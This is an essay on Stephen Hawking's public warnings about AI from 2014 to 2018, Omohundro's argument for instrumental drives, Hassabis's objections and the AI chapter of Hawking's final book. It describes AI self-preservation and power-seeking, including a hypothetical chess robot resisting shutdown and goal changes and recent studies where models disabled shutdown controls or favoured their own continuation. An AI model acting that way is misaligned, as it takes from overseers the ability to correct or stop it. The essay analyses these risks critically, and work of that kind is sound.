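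AI has moved a long way towards that line. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in its *Technical primer* (2026) that AI agents now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments for the companies that build them. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the condition "without human help" is not yet met. The leading companies expect that to change soon, according to the Associated Press' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). In *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026), Perrigo noted that OpenAI and Anthropic warn of the dangers of self-improving AI while they work to build it.

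Reaching Hawking's threshold would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. The AI Security Institute sees reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up, and Erdil put the chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent. The machine Hawking described in 2015 was hypothetical. Governments now want to measure his threshold, but what would happen beyond it is as uncertain as it was in 2015.

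### Omohundro's argument

Two readers doubted that AI would have dangerous goals. One asked whether it would have the drive to survive and reproduce that living things evolved over millions of generations. The other, a biologist, thought Hawking was treating AI as a new species competing for resources. The biologist wrote that species compete because natural selection favoured those that reproduced most, and that nothing similar had shaped AI.

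Hawking conceded that an AI, being designed rather than evolved, could in principle have any goals. But he cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for the view that an extremely intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources as a step towards whatever goal it had. He gave both readers this reply in the same words.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defined such drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) used the standard example, a robot whose only goal is to play good chess, to show that even a harmless goal can lead to trouble. The robot would have several tendencies that nobody has to program in. Like the systems that Russell and colleagues described in the priorities document, it would tend to avoid being switched off. It has a reason to get more computing power, which would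 improve its game, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people in the process. It also has a reason to resist any change to the goal, because a robot with a different goal would play less chess.

Omohundro also explained why advanced systems would come to behave in this consistent way. Suppose an agent prefers being in Memphis to being in New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, wasting time and energy for no gain. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove such flaws. Omohundro argued that it would end up close to the rational agent of economic theory, which rates every outcome on a single scale and picks the action with the best expected result.

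This answers the biologist's objection as stated, because evolution is only one source of a will to survive. Philosophers have since found a weaker point. Hawking wrote that AI will probably develop these drives "because" survival and resources would help it reach its goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
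- Many intelligent agents will therefore pursue it.
- They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back in the same way. Hawking's warning to the BBC depended on the third claim, but his Reddit answer depended only on the second, because there he concluded only that the drives "can cause problems" for people who lose their resources.

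Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. Tarsney imagines a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen goals and asks whether seeking power would usually be rational for it. In a sense it would, but often nobody can say which of two options carries more power without knowing what the agent wants. If one choice leads to outcomes A or B and another leads to C or D, the better choice depends on how much the agent values each. The prediction that an agent will seek power becomes firmer when it has a good chance of near-absolute power. This favours Hawking, who limited his claim to an "extremely intelligent" AI.

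Researchers have begun to look for such behaviour in existing systems. The results are mixed:

| Test | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices* | Gave ten models office-style computer tasks with a tempting shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control | Models took such shortcuts in about 5 per cent of runs, and much more often when the honest route was blocked |
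| Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin* | Put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system | Power-seeking in 0 to about 5 per cent of tasks, depending on the model |
| Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* | Asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system, casting each first as the old system and then as its successor | Most favoured whichever system they were playing in over 40 per cent of cases, but one did so in only 3.5 per cent |

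The high figures in the last test come from models recommending actions while playing a role, which is weaker evidence than what models do with real controls. Some laboratory systems have gone further and overridden safety instructions to avoid shutdown, according to a UN scientific panel whose report Rudaw covered in 2026. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that ambiguous instructions may explain much of the best-known result of this kind. The tendency exists but is far from universal, and the large differences between models suggest that training can reduce it, which fits Omohundro's "unless explicitly counteracted". Hawking's claim was about an AI far more intelligent than people, and none of these tests can settle what such an AI would do.

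### Who owns the machines

In the remaining question, a reader asked whether automation would cause mass unemployment or whether people would always find more work to do. Hawking didn't predict either, but wrote that if machines produced everything people need, the result would depend on how the wealth was distributed. Everyone could live in "luxurious leisure" if the machines' owners shared it, or most people could become miserably poor if the owners lobbied successfully against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome.

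In May he had told the Zeitgeist audience that automation might bring "great prosperity and equality". By October he was gloomier, or at least more specific. He proposed no policy and offered no evidence for the trend. His claim that technology was driving inequality needed some, because taxes and labour laws also affect inequality. The conditional part of his answer is much stronger because it doesn't depend on superintelligence, an intelligence explosion or a drive to survive. It also exposes a gap in his demand for AI with goals "aligned with ours", since a machine that did exactly what its owners wanted could still leave everyone else poor.

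## Whether Hawking changed his mind between 2016 and 2018

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, believed that he had eased Hawking's fears. In *The superhero of artificial intelligence*, Clemency Burton-Hill's February 2016 profile of him for The Observer, he described a four-hour private conversation with Hawking. He said that Hawking had seemed "quite reassured" and had since said nothing inflammatory about AI. Burton-Hill added that Hawking had not included AI among the threats to humanity he named around the time of his BBC Reith lectures a few weeks earlier.

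Hassabis also said that as they parted, Hawking typed that he wished him luck, then added that he didn't wish him too much. Hawking was joking, but he probably wouldn't have added the second part if he had no worries left.

Hassabis was not a neutral witness. In a conversation at Stanford reported by McDowell (2026), he recalled that when he pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010, the plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He had good reason to want a scientist as famous as Hawking to stop frightening people about AI. But he had signed the January 2015 letter himself, so he evidently thought the risks were real.

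### Hassabis's objection to outsiders

Hassabis's wider complaint was that people outside AI, however clever, reason about it from wrong assumptions. There is a good argument for this. Whether a machine would escape control depends on engineering details, such as what its designers train it to do, what it can access, and whether it can change its own code. People who don't know those details tend to imagine a single mind that wants things, learns everything and rewrites itself. If that picture is wrong, even a brilliant person can reason validly from it to a false conclusion. In his BBC interview, Hawking skipped several questions of this kind, including how fast a machine could redesign itself and whether anyone could stop it.

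The objection is stronger against that interview than against Hawking's position as a whole. Russell worked in AI, and he had put his name to the 2014 article and supplied the argument about slightly wrong goals before Hawking used it on Reddit. Nobody in 2016 had engineering experience of human-level AI, so Hassabis was extrapolating too, although with more direct knowledge of the field. Hawking also worried about who should own the machines, and knowing how to build them gives nobody special authority on that question.

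### What Hawking left out of his lists

The dates matter because the evidence for a change of mind was mostly that Hawking had stopped saying something. It is unclear exactly when the two men met. If they met before October 2015, Hawking gave his Reddit answers after the meeting, and those answers, though measured, don't read like those of someone who had stopped worrying. If they met later, his silence had lasted about four months at most when the profile appeared.

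The Reith lectures are even weaker evidence. Hawking (2016), *BBC Reith Lecture*, is entirely about black holes and contains no list of threats. Hawking listed threats in a question-and-answer session at the recording on 7 January, which R&D World (2016) reported before the BBC broadcast the lectures. Someone asked whether the world would end naturally or man would destroy it first. According to Varsity's *Hawking warns that humanity faces disaster from man-made threats*, Hawking named nuclear war, catastrophic global warming and genetically engineered viruses, and expected new technologies to add "new ways things can go wrong".

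AI would fit under "new technologies". More importantly, Hawking had named the same three threats in the Financial Times in December 2014, alongside his warning about AI. He left AI off that list when he was most alarmed about it, so leaving it off again in 2016 doesn't suggest he had become less worried. He was giving a stock answer to a common question, and he ended it with his usual hope that people would spread into space.

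Hawking said in that session that people had to recognise the dangers and control them, because "we are not going to stop making progress, or reverse it." He held much the same view on AI for the rest of his life.

### The speech in Cambridge and the article on jobs

On 17 October 2016 Hawking told an audience at Imperial College London that AI was likely to surpass humans, the student newspaper Felix (2016) reported. Two days later he opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million project of Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley to study what AI would mean for civilisation.

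In the transcript that the University of Cambridge published, Hawking said there was "no deep difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve, and concluded that computers could in theory exceed human intelligence. This argument is simpler than the one he had made at Zeitgeist, mainly because it assumes what he had used the example of an earthworm to prove. He hoped that AI might help to undo some of the damage industrialisation had done to nature, and he feared that it would give the few new ways to oppress the many. He proposed research as the remedy, as the January 2015 letter had, but said that "I and a few others" had called for it in 2014. He added that he was very glad someone had been listening.

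One of Hawking's warnings had changed since he answered questions on Reddit in October 2015. He had said then that the danger was AI's competence, not malice. Now he said AI could develop "a will of its own" that conflicted with the will of human beings. This doesn't contradict his earlier view, since a badly chosen goal also conflicts with what people want. But listeners could easily take the new phrase to mean a rebellion, the idea the teacher on Reddit had been trying to talk students out of.

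Hawking also called a computer's victory at the board game Go a sign of what was to come. Hassabis's company, DeepMind, had designed the program, AlphaGo, as The Times Magazine noted in a profile of him. So even if Hassabis had reassured Hawking about DeepMind, Hawking still cited its best-known success as evidence of how quickly the field was moving.

Silicon UK (2016) wrote that Hawking seemed to have "mellowed his stance", and CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, later wrote that he had toned down his rhetoric somewhat after 2014. That is fair compared with the BBC interview, but he had hardly mellowed since the article he wrote with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek. In Cambridge he repeated that article's warning that success in creating AI could be the last event in the history of civilisation.

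In December, Hawking wrote in The Guardian that factory automation had already decimated jobs in traditional manufacturing and that AI would probably extend the destruction "deep into the middle classes", leaving only the most caring, creative or supervisory roles. domain-b's *Stephen Hawking again warns against AI, says it could replace humans* (2017) quotes the passage. His prediction was a real change from his earlier answer to a Reddit user's question about mass unemployment, in which he had declined to predict it and had written about how owners might share the wealth. He now predicted large job losses, soon enough to matter to people already in work.

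Hawking proposed a political remedy. CSER's *Hawking on existential risk, inequality, and humility* (2016) describes the article as a call for elites to learn "a measure of humility", and quotes his view that humanity was at its most dangerous moment and needed to work together. The challenges he listed were environmental, from climate change to ocean acidification, and again did not include AI, although he had said six weeks earlier that it might end civilisation.

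### The principles and talks of 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers had collected a long list of views on how people should manage AI and tried to distil them into principles. Hawking endorsed the 23 that resulted.

The principles Hawking endorsed go well beyond the January 2015 letter. A legislative resolution on LegiScan, a database of American bills, reproduces them. One is that people should plan for "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact. Another is that any AI that can rapidly improve or copy itself should be under "strict safety and control measures". On Reddit, Hawking had identified self-improvement as the important threshold but hadn't said what anyone should do about it. By endorsing the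 principles, he backed allowing the work under tight control. The principles are milder on weapons than the letter he had signed in July 2015, which called for a ban. Under the principles, countries should avoid an arms race.

Hawking's endorsement shows what he would accept, though he might have put it differently himself. In March he told The Times that dealing with the threat might take "some form of world government", a phrase the World Economic Forum (2017) repeated in its report. This was a far larger remedy than research, and he doesn't seem to have developed the idea.

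He spoke at much greater length in April, in a video for the GMIC technology conference in Beijing. Hawking (2017), in *让人工智能造福人类及其赖以生存的家园* ("Making AI benefit humanity and the home it depends on"), repeated the core of the BBC interview nearly word for word. He recalled saying that full AI could end the human race, this time adding autonomous weapons as an example of how, and then apologised to the audience for the talk of doom. These remarks must be close to what Hassabis considered inflammatory.

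In the same talk Hawking said that people cannot know whether AI will help them infinitely, ignore and sideline them, or conceivably destroy them. Rollo Carpenter, the creator of Cleverbot, had used almost exactly these words in reply to him on the BBC's website in 2014. Hawking also repeated Carpenter's belief that people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time", but attributed it to "others" and said that he was not so sure. So he, or whoever helped him draft the talk, had adopted Carpenter's uncertainty without his optimism. This is the best evidence that Hawking's view shifted in these years, though the shift was fairly small.

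In Beijing, Hawking asked for more research, because existing methods of steering AI were "inadequate" to the problem of control, and asked technologists to support international treaties. He also borrowed a sentence from the January 2015 letter about maximising AI's benefit to society, adding before it that "perhaps we should all stop for a moment". He wanted people to stop and refocus their research, not halt it, so it would be a stretch to call this a proposal for a pause. He borrowed another part of the letter carelessly. Its signatories had said that AI research concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", but Hawking said this of an expert panel that had met to discuss the long-term future of AI.

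### Two tones in one week

Two statements published within days of each other in late 2017 give different impressions of whether Hawking was an optimist or a pessimist about AI. At the start of November, Wired printed an interview in which he said, "I fear that AI may replace humans altogether." Price (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, reported this as a belief that robots would one day replace humanity completely, but Hawking said only that he feared it might happen.

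He gave a new reason. If people design computer viruses, he said, then someone will design AI that improves and copies itself, and this will be "a new form of life that outperforms humans". On Reddit he had worried that well-meaning engineers would give a machine the wrong goal, but now he worried that one of the many people able to build something dangerous would go ahead. His argument is strong if there are many such people. If a thousand people could each build such a system, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing it, somebody almost certainly would. But the most advanced AI takes far more money and computing power than a virus, so far fewer people are in a position to try.

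This argument also weakens the case for research, the remedy he had favoured since 2014. Research can teach careful developers how to make AI safe, but it doesn't stop a reckless one from ignoring the findings. Christian Today's *Stephen Hawking on aliens and artificial intelligence* reports that he told Wired we should keep developing AI while minding its "very real dangers". He also wanted humanity to find a second planet, but neither measure would do much to stop a reckless developer.

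On 6 November he addressed the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, in a recorded talk. "I am an optimist," he said, adding that he believed people could create AI that works "in harmony with us". Ingham (2018), in Factor magazine's *Stephen Hawking*, gives the fullest account of the talk and argues that the headlines about doom had missed how balanced Hawking was. Hawking recommended "best practice and effective management" in every area of development, work across disciplines, and preparation well in advance. He also described, apparently with approval, how members of the European Parliament had called for rules on robots and a European agency to advise on them. The 2015 letter on research included no such proposal for regulation.

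Hawking's wording had become milder in one respect and stronger in another. In Cambridge and Beijing he had said that success in creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation but could also be "the last". He now said "or the worst", which is milder because people can survive a worst event. But to his sentence about AI developing a will of its own, he added that it "could destroy us". *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All* (Detrick, 2017) was probably the most accurate headline of the week. The difference between the two statements owes more to the occasion than to any change of mind, since technology investors and founders are a natural audience for a call for good management.

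### The chapter in the last book

Hawking died in March 2018. *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out that October with a chapter called *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, which looks like the obvious place to find his final view. It is a poor guide to his last months, because so much of it is older:

| Passage in the chapter | Where Hawking had already used it |
|---|---|
| Outsmarted financial markets; the message from aliens | Article with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, 2014 |
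| Slow biological evolution; people "superseded" | BBC interview, December 2014 |
| The earthworm's brain; learning from fire | Zeitgeist talk, May 2015 |
| Einstein's parents, the snails and the anthill | Reddit answers, October 2015 |
| History as "the history of stupidity" | Speech in Cambridge, October 2016 |
| The account of the January 2015 letter; HAL and the kill switch | Talk for Beijing, April 2017 |

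In that account Hawking wrote that he, Musk and many AI experts had signed an open letter "calling for serious research" into AI's impact on society. He credited FLI with drafting it, which fits the other evidence that he didn't write it himself. He explained that the letter was meant to make researchers pay more attention to AI safety, and to be "informative but not alarmist" for politicians and the public. The first of these aims is a reasonable summary of the letter's one recommendation.

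A few pages earlier, however, whole sentences from the letter appear as Hawking's own prose, without quotation marks. The borrowed text ends with the mild line about avoiding "potential pitfalls". The 2014 line about the last event in human history, which the letter had left out, follows almost immediately. A reader of the chapter could easily conclude that the signatories had been more frightened than they said.

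Hawking began the book in 2017 and left it unfinished. His family and academic colleagues completed it with material from his archive, according to the AFP report in Dawn, and Physics World reported that the publishers filled the gaps with his old speeches, interviews and essays. His daughter Lucy, quoted in Verdict, also credited the Stephen Hawking Estate and called the contents his "final thoughts". That description is only loosely true of the AI chapter. Its one forecast about work is that automation may bring "great prosperity and equality", a phrase from May 2015. By October 2015 he thought the trend was towards inequality, and by December 2016 he expected AI to destroy middle-class jobs, but the chapter includes neither view.

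Hawking had already combined much of the same material for Beijing, so not all of the combining was the editors' work. They also improved the text in places. In Beijing he had said that AI "would take off on its own", and the book introduces this as "the concern". But nobody outside the group that finished the book can tell whether he or a colleague chose the softer wording.

### Hassabis's own change of mind

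One of Hassabis's reasons for reassurance in the 2016 profile was that human-level AI was still "decades away". In October 2026, *'It's Soon'* in The Free Press Journal reported that he expected it within two to three years and quoted him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and one test he has proposed is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. If he is right, such a system will arrive in 2028 or 2029, about thirteen years after the profile, whereas "decades" implied 2036 at the earliest.

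This weakens the objection to outsiders more than it vindicates Hawking. Hassabis knew the engineering as well as anyone, yet by his own later estimate, he had expected too long a wait. Hawking's guess of a century, made at Zeitgeist, was no better. An earlier date makes the outcome more dangerous only by leaving less time to prepare. A forecast of when such a system will arrive doesn't show whether engineers can keep it under control.

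It is also impossible to tell from the revised forecast what Hawking thought when Hassabis left. He may well have been reassured about DeepMind or Hassabis. But by his own reasoning on Reddit, "decades away" was never a good reason to relax, because the research needed to make AI beneficial might take decades too.
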